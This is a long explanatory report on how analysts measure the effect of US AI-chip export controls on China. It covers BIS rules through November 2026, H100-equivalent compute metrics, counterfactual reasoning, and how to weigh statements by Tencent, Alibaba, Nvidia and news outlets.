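# How analysts measure the effect of chip export controls on China's AI capability

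## What the controls restrict and what measuring their effect requires

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines and software used to make them. Analysts, journalists and officials still disagree about whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI, and by how much. They disagree partly about the facts, because there are no public records of smuggling and Chinese companies disclose little. But much of the disagreement arises because people measure different things and call each of them the effect of the controls.

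An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and both building and using a model consist mostly of multiplying and adding. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once. The best-known AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (eight binary digits each). The chip also has to fetch the weights from memory, so makers put stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. It also has to exchange results with other chips, often thousands of them wired together into a cluster. "Compute" is the general word for the computing power this hardware provides.

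Developers need compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against huge amounts of data, which occupies a large cluster for weeks or months. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, could take millions by 2030. Inference runs the finished model for users. Each answer takes little compute, but a popular service produces enormous numbers of them. A country short of compute may therefore train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, and it has some choice among these.

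### The rules from 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first package on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes new licence requirements for advanced chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and supplies to Chinese factories making processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The chip rule had two criteria, arithmetic speed and the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia stayed within the rule by making the A800 and H800, which kept the same arithmetic speed but had slower links. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese customers bought well over 200,000 of these chips in about a year.

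BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the criterion about links. The rule now used two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. A lighter procedure covered chips somewhat below those thresholds.

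Nvidia also designed its H20 chip to fit the new thresholds. The H20 has a peak of 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 2.9. Both figures are below the thresholds for the lighter procedure, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP above 1,600.

The 2023 package also required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so that a firm could not avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). CSET pointed out at the time that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers.

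In December 2024, BIS shifted its focus to China's own chipmaking. It added controls on HBM, 24 categories of manufacturing equipment and three kinds of chip software, and put 140 companies on its Entity List of restricted parties, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, was much broader and would have set licensing tiers for the whole world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

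On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, linked the decision to worries that the H20's fast connections would make it suitable for supercomputers. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

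A larger loosening followed on 15 January 2026, when BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The change covers Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has better memory. The conditions in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) include testing in the United States, screening of the buyer's own customers, and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the cap would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s.

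Far fewer chips than that arrived, this time because China's government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, let in only a few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) puts the company's licensed sales to China of the H200 and related chips at $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that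 would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments without explaining why.

The latest rule covers rented computing power. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this threshold at 758 H100s, which is under 1% of the 100,000-chip cluster that CSIS uses as the scale of a leading American training run. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule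 also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States.

BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting, but lawyers dispute that reading. Whether BIS is right determines whether a good part of the compute that Chinese firms rented in 2024 and 2025 resulted from a failure of enforcement or a gap in the law.

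### From a rule to an effect

Export controls can affect the chips that Chinese buyers obtain, which in turn affects the compute they can actually use, then the models they train and run, and finally what the country can do as a result, which is what policymakers care about. Most evidence covers a single step in this chain, while most headlines are about the final outcome.

At each step along the chain, an inference to the next step can fail. A rule that looked strict let through the A800 and H800, which were nearly equivalent to the restricted chips, and few H200s arrived even though the rule was permissive. ChinaTalk doubts how well smuggled Nvidia chips work in large clusters, because Nvidia will not service them. Chips rented abroad add to a lab's compute but don't appear in import figures. The same amount of usable compute can also produce better or worse models, because engineers find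 more efficient methods and some developers use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A strong model may still add little to national capability if few hospitals, factories or army units use it.

Even a perfect measurement of any link would not be a measurement of the controls' effect. An effect is a difference:

effect of the controls = what happened − what would have happened without them

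The second term is the counterfactual, and nobody observes it; analysts have to estimate it from earlier trends, comparisons or models.

Suppose a company would have bought 100,000 H100s without the controls but imports only 20,000 under them. It also buys Huawei chips equivalent in compute to 30,000 H100s and rents another 40,000 H100s abroad, neither of which it would otherwise have done. It ends up with the equivalent of 90,000 H100s. Its imports are down by 80,000 but its compute is down by only 10,000, so the fall in imports overstates the loss of compute eightfold.

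The same goes for capability lag, the time between an American model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Suppose the lag is eight months. If it would have been six without the controls, they account for two months. If Chinese labs would have trailed by eight months anyway, because of talent, money or a later start, the controls account for none of the lag. A shrinking lag does not prove that the controls failed, because without them a lag that fell from twelve months to eight might have fallen to four.

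An analyst also has to choose which controls to remove in the counterfactual. Removing every chip control since 2022 and removing only the rule of November 2026 will lead to different estimates. Beijing's import block complicates the choice. American law permitted those H200s and the Chinese government kept most of them out, so counted narrowly, their absence is China's own doing. Yet Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency is partly a response to four years of American restrictions. Tang and Tran describe the policy as long-standing and see no sign that the H200 licences have altered it, which suggests that some of the reluctance to import would exist without the controls. The amount is guesswork, but analysts have to assume some answer, whether or not they state it.

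### The H100-equivalent and what it misses

To add up different chips, analysts commonly convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The research group Epoch AI uses the method, and ChinaTalk follows it:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers purchased 1,495,352 H20s. Each has about 0.15 of an H100's speed (296/1,979), so together they equal roughly 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese chip in the same estimate, rates about 0.77, so 650,000 of them equal 499,000 H100e, more than twice the H20 total with fewer than half as many chips.

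That ranking is reasonable for training, where arithmetic is usually the constraint, but it can be badly misleading for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's weights. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory, so it can generate at most 48 tokens a second for a single user. The H20 has faster memory, which reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second and allows at most 57 tokens. The H20's weak arithmetic hardly matters here, because at two operations per weight it could process about 2,100 tokens a second if the memory could deliver the weights that fast.

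Measured by memory bandwidth, the same 1.5 million H20s would be worth about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the standard figure. Neither figure is the true one, because the chips' relative performance depends on the workload. Operators serve many users together, so one pass through the weights yields a token for each of them. As the group grows, arithmetic becomes the limit again and the H100 outperforms the H20. Reading a long prompt also depends heavily on arithmetic. ChinaTalk judges that the H20 is arguably the better chip for inference, and that H100e is "better designed for measuring training strength". BIS also seems to think memory bandwidth matters, since its January 2026 rule limits it as well as TPP.

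For the Ascend, the formula probably errs in the other direction, overstating what the chip can do. It uses the peak speed from the specification, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how much of that speed Huawei's hardware and software deliver in practice. An H100e total is best read as a measure of theoretical computing capacity. Two countries with the same total, or one country in two different years, may differ a good deal in what they can do with it.

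### Several aims, several yardsticks

Whether the controls are working depends on their purpose, and officials have given more than one. When they announced the October 2022 controls, they cited weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and human rights abuses. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), in the same weeks BIS also cited National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. By October 2023, BIS was specifically concerned with chips that could train frontier models of military value. The December 2024 package was expressly meant to slow China's production of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

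Denying military use is the hardest of these to check. The relevant evidence is which systems the Chinese armed forces field and how well they work. Analysts can infer little about either from a national chip count, because a targeting system may need only a modest share of the country's compute. CSET examined the 2023 rules in detail but left open their effect on Chinese weapons and military modernisation.

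Measuring America's lead over China requires data on both countries, and the lead can grow because America builds faster at home, even if the controls contribute nothing. To measure whether the controls slow frontier training, analysts need to know the size of the largest cluster that one Chinese lab can assemble and of the models it trains there. For the effect on China's chip industry, the relevant measures are domestic output, the share of working chips per wafer and the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

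These yardsticks can give opposite results. Cutting off Nvidia's chips hampers Chinese labs now but also gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA after the November 2026 rule that he expected the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term and Chinese industry to become less exposed to foreign restrictions over time. People who agree on the facts could still call that a success if they care about the next two years, or a mistake if they care about the next ten.

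The H200 decision added another aim. In a statement from BIS (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler defended the sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A rise in Nvidia's Chinese sales counts as success by that standard, but as failure if the aim is to slow frontier training. Tang and Tran conclude that Washington has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops.

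Without an agreed goal, analysts tend to measure whatever they can count. The CSIS paper calls this "legibility theater," meaning the measurement of what is easy to quantify instead of what matters. Its own figures are an example. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025, counting an H20 the same as a far faster American chip. It then argued that such totals miss the decisive question of whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one lab to match the Americans. CSIS thought China could already equal the largest American training runs of the day, despite having a third as many chips.

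## What companies say about their own chip supply

The people who buy and sell the chips know the most about Chinese chip supply. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan AI models, knows how many Nvidia processors it has, while outside analysts have to estimate. But no law requires Tencent to publish the number, and its executives have reasons to sound relaxed about chips in one quarter and worried in the next. Their statements are only useful if readers have some idea of what each speaker was required to disclose and stood to gain.

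### Duties and motives

Securities filings carry the heaviest obligations. Under American law, Nvidia's chief executive and finance chief personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and investors can sue over a material falsehood. Hong Kong's listing rules require Tencent's announcements to be accurate and complete in all material respects, and auditors check the annual accounts. Neither set of rules requires a company to disclose how many chips it has. Tencent's closest published figure is capital expenditure, which its *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) defines as mainly IT infrastructure, data centres, land use rights, offices and intellectual property. A rise in that total could reflect more Nvidia chips, more Huawei chips, higher chip prices or new offices.

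Executives can speak more freely on earnings calls, where they take questions from analysts after the results come out. They can decline to answer, and although a false statement of fact can get them into trouble, they have much more latitude with forecasts. Tencent (2025) opened its third-quarter call with the usual warning that its forward-looking statements might not come true. Executives have reasons both to overstate and to understate their chip supply. Investors who fear that a company is falling behind in AI want to hear that it has plenty of chips, but when growth disappoints, a shortage caused by US export controls is a better excuse than weak demand.

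A company going public has to publish a prospectus, and its directors can be liable for omissions as well as errors, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. Moore Threads and Biren, two Chinese designers of AI chips, went public in December 2025 and January 2026. Both had been on the US Entity List since October 2023, and both had to warn investors that American restrictions could disrupt their supplies. Such a warning is weak evidence of actual harm, because a company would include it whether or not it had been harmed. A chip designer can also tell investors that the controls help it by keeping out its strongest competitor. The financial tables are more useful than the prose, because auditors have checked them and they can show inventories, advance payments to suppliers and, for an AI lab, spending on rented compute.

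Founders of private companies can say more or less what they like in interviews. The most quoted remark about chip supply comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. When the Chinese outlet 36Kr asked about raising money in July 2024, Liang answered that money had never been the problem, but the embargo on high-end chips was. This is more believable than most such remarks because Liang's own hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so there were no outside investors to reassure. However, it also made DeepSeek look good, since the lab's reputation rests on doing a lot with little. The remark is good evidence that chips were the tightest constraint on one well-funded lab in 2024. It doesn't show the size of that constraint, because Liang did not say how many chips DeepSeek lacked or what it would have built with them.

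Labs that depend on outside funding have a stronger motive to sound confident. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese lab Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". As Hindustan Times points out, Z.ai and its smaller rivals are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Tang may have been right, but admitting that Z.ai was running out of compute would have hurt its fundraising.

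### Tencent from 2023 to 2026

Tencent has talked about its chips more often than most Chinese companies and has been publicly listed throughout the period of export controls, so analysts can put its statements in date order and compare them with its financial accounts.

In April 2023 Tencent estimated that systems using Nvidia's H800, the chip made to comply with the first American rules, would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. Asia Financial's *US Chip Sanctions Have Hardly Impacted China's AI Capability* (2023), based on a Reuters story, cites the figure as a sign that even slowed-down chips were an improvement. But the estimate compares the H800 with Tencent's older hardware. Measuring the effect of the controls would mean comparing the four days with the time the same run would have taken on unrestricted H100s. Industry experts in the same article thought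 the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer on some AI tasks. If that held for Tencent's model, an H100 system would have needed between 3.1 and 3.6 days, so the controls added less than a day. The early rules may well have had little effect, but the drop from 11 days to four is not evidence of that.

BIS then banned the H800 in October 2023. A month later Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that it had enough Nvidia chips to develop Hunyuan "for at least a couple more generations" and that the ban would not affect its AI capability in the near term. Lau expected the ban to hurt Tencent's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023). Tencent planned to keep its best chips for training and move inference to weaker ones. It had been the first company to order the H800,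 as South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions* noted, so the claim of a large stockpile was plausible. However, a "generation" is not a fixed amount of compute, because Tencent decides how much to use for each one.

Tencent's capital expenditure was 76.8 billion yuan in 2024, almost half of it (36.6 billion) in the fourth quarter. The table below pairs each later statement with Tencent's capital expenditure in the quarter it was reporting.

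| Date of statement | What Tencent said about chips | Quarter reported | Capital expenditure, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Large stockpile, enough to train several more generations | Q1 2025 | 27.5 |
| August 2025 | Enough to train models for several years | Q2 2025 | 19.1 |
| November 2025 | Enough for internal use, but scarce chips hold back spending and cloud growth | Q3 2025 | 13.0 |
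| August 2026 | Purchases of compute "substantially stepped up" | Q2 2026 | 52.8 |
| November 2026 | New rule "sets everyone back in China" | Q3 2026 | 81.4 |

The May 2025 statement came a month after Washington imposed the licence requirement on Nvidia's H20. According to ITZine's *Tencent успешно накопила крупный запас графических процессоров*, a Russian report on the call, Lau also said that Tencent was moving away from the American belief in ever larger training runs and getting very good results from smaller clusters. That context matters for interpreting "enough". A company that cannot buy more chips will tend to choose plans that fit the chips it has, and can then truthfully report that it has enough for them. Its statement doesn't cover what it would have attempted with free access to Nvidia's products.

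The November 2025 call is more informative because management made two claims that seem to conflict. It said Tencent had enough chips for its own use, but that spending for the year would fall below earlier guidance. An analyst asked whether the cut reflected chip availability, a new strategy or lower expectations of demand, and management blamed availability alone. Both claims can be true if, as Lau described, Tencent served its own models first and left cloud customers with too few chips. In *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*, Sun quotes Lau as saying that without the constraint "our cloud revenue would be growing more quickly". This counterfactual claim is plausible, but it doesn't include a figure.

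The accounts support part of this. Spending fell to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24% less than a year earlier. The total for 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, slightly above 2024, as management had forecast on the call. The third-quarter drop could reflect either a shortage of chips to buy or greater caution about spending, and the accounts do not show which.

Tencent was also using A100s and H100s overseas while supply limited growth on the mainland, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. A month after the November call, reports emerged that the Japanese company Datasection would provide Tencent with tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips. In October 2026 Tencent reportedly rented another 100,000 from Oracle, which pulled out the following month, according to ServerNews' *Tencent*. A company with enough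 chips to stay competitive for several years would be unlikely to want that many more, so by "enough" Tencent probably meant only enough to keep operating.

Tencent's capital expenditure then rose sharply. Its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) lists 31.9 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 billion for the second. The third quarter added 81.4 billion, bringing the nine-month total to 166 billion, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. The figure of 65.1 billion also cited for the third quarter is the cash Tencent paid for capital items in that period, according to am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍*.

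Even the larger figure leaves out Tencent's prepayments for compute. Tencent (2026) reported free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of minus 13.8 billion yuan for the second quarter, and said that it would have been plus 37.6 billion without the prepayments, which therefore came to 51.4 billion. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) gives equivalent third-quarter figures of minus 69.1 billion and plus 16.9 billion, which implies another 86 billion in prepayments. Tencent booked the prepayments under operating cash flow, separately from its payments for capital items, and together they are slightly larger than its capital expenditure in the same six months. Some may be for rented capacity, and some may show up as capital expenditure later. An analyst who follows only capital expenditure could miss a very large part of what Tencent is paying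 for compute.

These payments are better evidence of scarcity than anything Lau said in 2025, because buyers rarely pay so much in advance for goods they can get at any time. They aren't a response to the November 2026 rule on rented compute, since the quarter ended six weeks before BIS issued it. They also don't show how much compute Tencent obtained, because higher prices raise spending just as more chips do. Estimating the number of chips from spending requires price data, which is part of the methods for counting chips.

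On 18 November 2026, two days after BIS filed the rule, Lau said the rule left everyone with less advanced compute and would probably delay Tencent's next models (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, did not expect the rule to harm cloud revenue substantially, because the cloud business mainly runs inference and Tencent's newer models need only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

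That is the reverse of what Tencent said in 2023, when it expected its own models to be safe and its cloud business to suffer. The reversal is probably real and not just a change of tone. In 2023 Tencent had a stock of nearly new H800s for training and nothing comparable to rent out. By 2026 that stock was old, Chinese chips had become good enough for much of the inference, and training had come to depend on advanced chips abroad. The remarks suggest that the controls limit training more than inference, which is more useful to know than the headline claim that everyone has been set back. Lau could not measure rivals' losses, and saying "everyone" reassures investors, who care most about whether Tencent is losing ground to Alibaba or ByteDance.

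### Alibaba's warning

Alibaba was blaming the controls as early as November 2023, when it called off a planned spin-off of its cloud business and cited the newly widened chip rules. In the quarter to September 2026, its revenue from AI cloud and compute services rose 53% to nearly 61 billion yuan, and its capital expenditure rose 60% to 50.5 billion. Revenue figures can't show whether the fears of 2023 were exaggerated or whether the business would have grown even faster with free access to chips.

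Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November 2026 that the company might cut its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity, and that 2027 and 2028 could be the tightest years for compute in China. Because of the new rule, Wu expected cloud revenue to grow by 30% to 45% in the next financial year, before growth recovered to more than 50% in 2028, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. If growth would have stayed at 50% without the rule, the forecast implies that the rule will reduce cloud revenue by 3% to 13%. This is about as close as any executive has come to quantifying the effect of the controls, but a sales forecast gives little indication of what Alibaba's models will be able to do.

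Wu had other reasons to prepare investors for less spending. Alibaba had just reported negative free cash flow of 34.5 billion yuan and an adjusted profit well below expectations, and its market value had more than halved in about a year. The company had raised about $10.2 billion in August by selling shares, after Wu said spending would exceed the original targets (cash.ch's *Chinesischer KI-Boom*). Wu could cite an American rule as a respectable reason to cut back a plan that had become hard to finance.

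Wu also said on the call that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, and that the great majority of models would eventually train entirely on Chinese chips. In this case, Alibaba has an incentive to overstate its progress. In September it called T-Head's V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, but Wu expects mass production only in 2027 and 2028. Even if the chip is as good as Alibaba says, it may do nothing to ease the shortage before then.

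### Nvidia's accounts and Nvidia's arguments

Nvidia's accounts are the most detailed public record of legal chip sales to China. For the financial year to January 2025, it reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China including Hong Kong, 13% of its total. Nvidia bases that figure on customers' billing addresses, which can differ from where the chips go. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue that year, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. A Chinese company's purchase through a foreign office can therefore appear under another country, as can a shipment that a permitted buyer later diverts to China.

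The H20 episode in 2025 is easier to interpret because it concerns one chip and one rule. Sales figures come closer to measuring the compute China went without than Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge, which measures the company's own loss on stock and orders. In the quarter after the charge, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere, and total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Sales in the previous quarter must therefore have been around $4.6 billion, even though the rule took effect before that quarter ended. This effect can be dated more precisely than most effects of the controls, but it covers only Nvidia's legal sales of one product, not China's total compute.

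Nvidia has mostly argued in public that the controls hurt America. After those results, chief executive Jensen Huang said that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year if it could offer competitive products, and that Chinese customers would otherwise have their own alternatives. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Chinese alternatives were plentiful and nearly as good, Nvidia could hardly expect to sell almost three times as much in China as it had in its best year. The $50 billion figure comes from a company lobbying for permission to sell, and is if anything an estimate of how much unmet demand the controls had created.

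Huawei executives have made stronger claims than Nvidia about Chinese alternatives to American chips. In August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a Huawei board member, said that hardware companies led by Huawei should already be able to largely overcome the American restrictions on compute. Although Nvidia and Huawei are rivals, their agreement is weak evidence because both benefit if people believe that Huawei's chips are good enough. Huawei gains customers, and Nvidia gains an argument for lifting the controls.

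Nvidia's message has also varied with the audience. In May 2023 it said that the rules required it to create "an expanding gap between the two markets" and, in the same statement, that it offered products as competitive as possible in each. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, added that the gap would grow quickly as training requirements doubled every six to 12 months. Nvidia wanted regulators to see its slower chips as sufficient restraint, and the forecast supported that case, but BIS banned the chips five months later.

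Nvidia's statements on diversion deserve the least weight. In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Nvidia earns its revenue on the first sale wherever the chip ends up, so it had little to gain from looking hard. Its incentives changed in November 2026, when Huang briefly lost his job over an alleged link to Chinese intelligence. The board set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export compliance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, and on 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips, which makes them harder to smuggle. This location data could eventually provide much better evidence on diversion than executives' statements.

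### A test for company statements

Four questions help to decide how much a company statement is worth:

- Is it costly? A statement counts for more if it hurts the speaker's share price, sales or legal position.
- Is it specific? It should name a product, a quantity or a date.
- Is it checkable? Someone outside the company should be able to find out whether it was true.
- Is it consistent? It should fit what the speaker said before and what the company did with its money.

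Tencent's 2023 claim about the H800 served its commercial interest, since it rents out computing power and a fast new system is a selling point. The claim is very specific, but outsiders had no way to repeat the training run. It is consistent with Tencent's rush to order H800s and its later decision to save them for training. Even if the new system was much faster than the old one, the comparison doesn't show the effect of the controls, because the old system is the wrong baseline. Answering the four questions won't reveal this kind of mistake, so it helps to check first what the speaker is comparing.

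Lau's remark that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" was somewhat against Tencent's interest, because it came with an admission that the company's next models would probably be late. Lau didn't say how many chips were affected or how long the delay would be, so nobody can check the remark directly, although a long wait between Hy4, the model Tencent was then training, and its successor would be consistent with it. The remark sounds inconsistent with the August 2025 claim that Tencent had enough chips for years, but the rule had changed in between, and the 2026 prepayments suggest that Tencent already wanted far more compute than it had. The remark is decent evidence that the rule hurts training at Tencent, but it doesn't show by how much.

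Wu's growth forecast is the strongest of these statements. It went against Alibaba's interest, because Wu was telling investors to expect slower growth in the part of the company they valued most. It also gave a range and a period, so anyone can check it against the accounts in 2028. If cloud revenue grows by 60%, Wu was wrong about the damage. If it grows by 35%, the forecast will have been accurate, but weak demand or Alibaba's own decision to spend less could still have caused the slowdown. Wu may also have set the forecast low, since executives like to set targets they expect to beat.

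## How sector analysts and news reports reach a verdict

Most readers see company statements in news reports, mixed with the views of brokers, consultants, think tanks, investors and anonymous sources. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing power drew a lot of this coverage. Within two weeks, several outlets were reporting that the rule would set Chinese AI back, and some reported that it had already begun to. Much of this reporting comes from a few insiders and one set of market data.

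### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The most influential report was a Reuters story that appeared on 26 November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, as The Business Times titled it, cited two people familiar with the matter. They said Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them blamed the delay partly on American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That person also said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay this until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

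The source described two delays, one observed and one predicted, and gave them different causes. The observed delay was a few weeks at most when Reuters wrote about it, and the rule probably had little to do with it. A model due in November should have been through much of its training by the 19th, when the rule took effect, and existing rentals had a 90-day grace period. Z.ai had also told investors in September that it had enough compute to keep developing larger models, according to Cailian Press' *智谱：算力初具规模* (2026). The source linked the longer delay, which had not happened yet, to the rule.

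A person with knowledge of Moonshot AI's operations told Reuters that the Beijing lab, which makes the Kimi models, expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing access entirely. This person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so the "usual" interval is based on only two gaps, and K4 would normally be due in about January 2027. The forecast also depends on a complete loss of access, which is far from certain. BIS will consider licences case by case, according to VOA, and Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe.

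A late release would not be enough to confirm either claim. For GLM-5.5, a schedule written before the rule, the training run's start and stop dates, and Z.ai's account of what delayed it would help. For Moonshot, the key evidence would be refused licences or cancelled contracts, followed by a long wait for K4. Model names are a poor measure because labs choose them. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (weights), and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about three trillion. If Z.ai is right about GLM-5.4, Z.ai's users may have lost little by waiting for GLM-5.5.

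Comparing delays across labs would be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the rule is the main cause of delays, Moonshot and Alibaba should have longer delays than DeepSeek. If all of them are delayed by about the same amount, a shared problem such as the safeguards against distillation becomes a better explanation.

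Chinese labs also miss deadlines for other reasons. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. Analysts could reasonably blame that delay on the American controls, on Huawei or on Beijing.

### One source in many places

The Reuters story changed as other outlets passed it on. VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng*, a summary of a CNBC report, presents Z.ai's delay as one of the first effects of the chip restrictions, although Reuters' source had blamed the delay so far on distillation safeguards. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* reports that "two sources confirmed" the distillation explanation, which only one person had given. It also attributes a warning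 of longer development cycles to Moonshot, which had not responded to Reuters.

UA.News' *Chinese AI company Z.AI falls behind schedule on new model* credits the story to The Japan Times. A reader who had already seen the story in The Business Times could easily think that two newspapers had confirmed the delay. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, is more careful. The article cites the German outlet heise, which had cited Reuters and The Information, and attributes all the details to insiders. The Information also did some of its own reporting, including that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. This adds some evidence, although the two news organisations could have talked to the same insider.

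News reports can also cite different firms for figures that come from one source. In coverage of the rule, The Straits Times quoted an analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, who said that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Hindustan Times cited the Chinese broker Everbright Securities for Huawei's share, a fifth, and the Swiss bank UBS for Chinese suppliers' combined share, 40%. Dir.bg's *Nvidia губи Китай* had already listed all three shares in a summary of one count by the market-research firm IDC, which found 55% for Nvidia, about 20% for Huawei and 41% for all Chinese suppliers. The three firms were probably all using IDC's data, so an error in IDC's count would make all three figures wrong.

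Copying also introduces mistakes. Dir.bg gives Nvidia's share before the sanctions as 95%, but 조's *엔비디아 중국 점유율 95%→55% 급감...빈자리는 화웨이가 메워* dates the same figure to 2024. 聯合新聞網's *陸產AI晶片市占大躍進 搶下本土市場半壁江山* cites IDC as putting Chinese suppliers at 30% that year. If that is right, Nvidia's share in 2024 was at most 70%. The later date makes a decline over several years look as if it happened in one.

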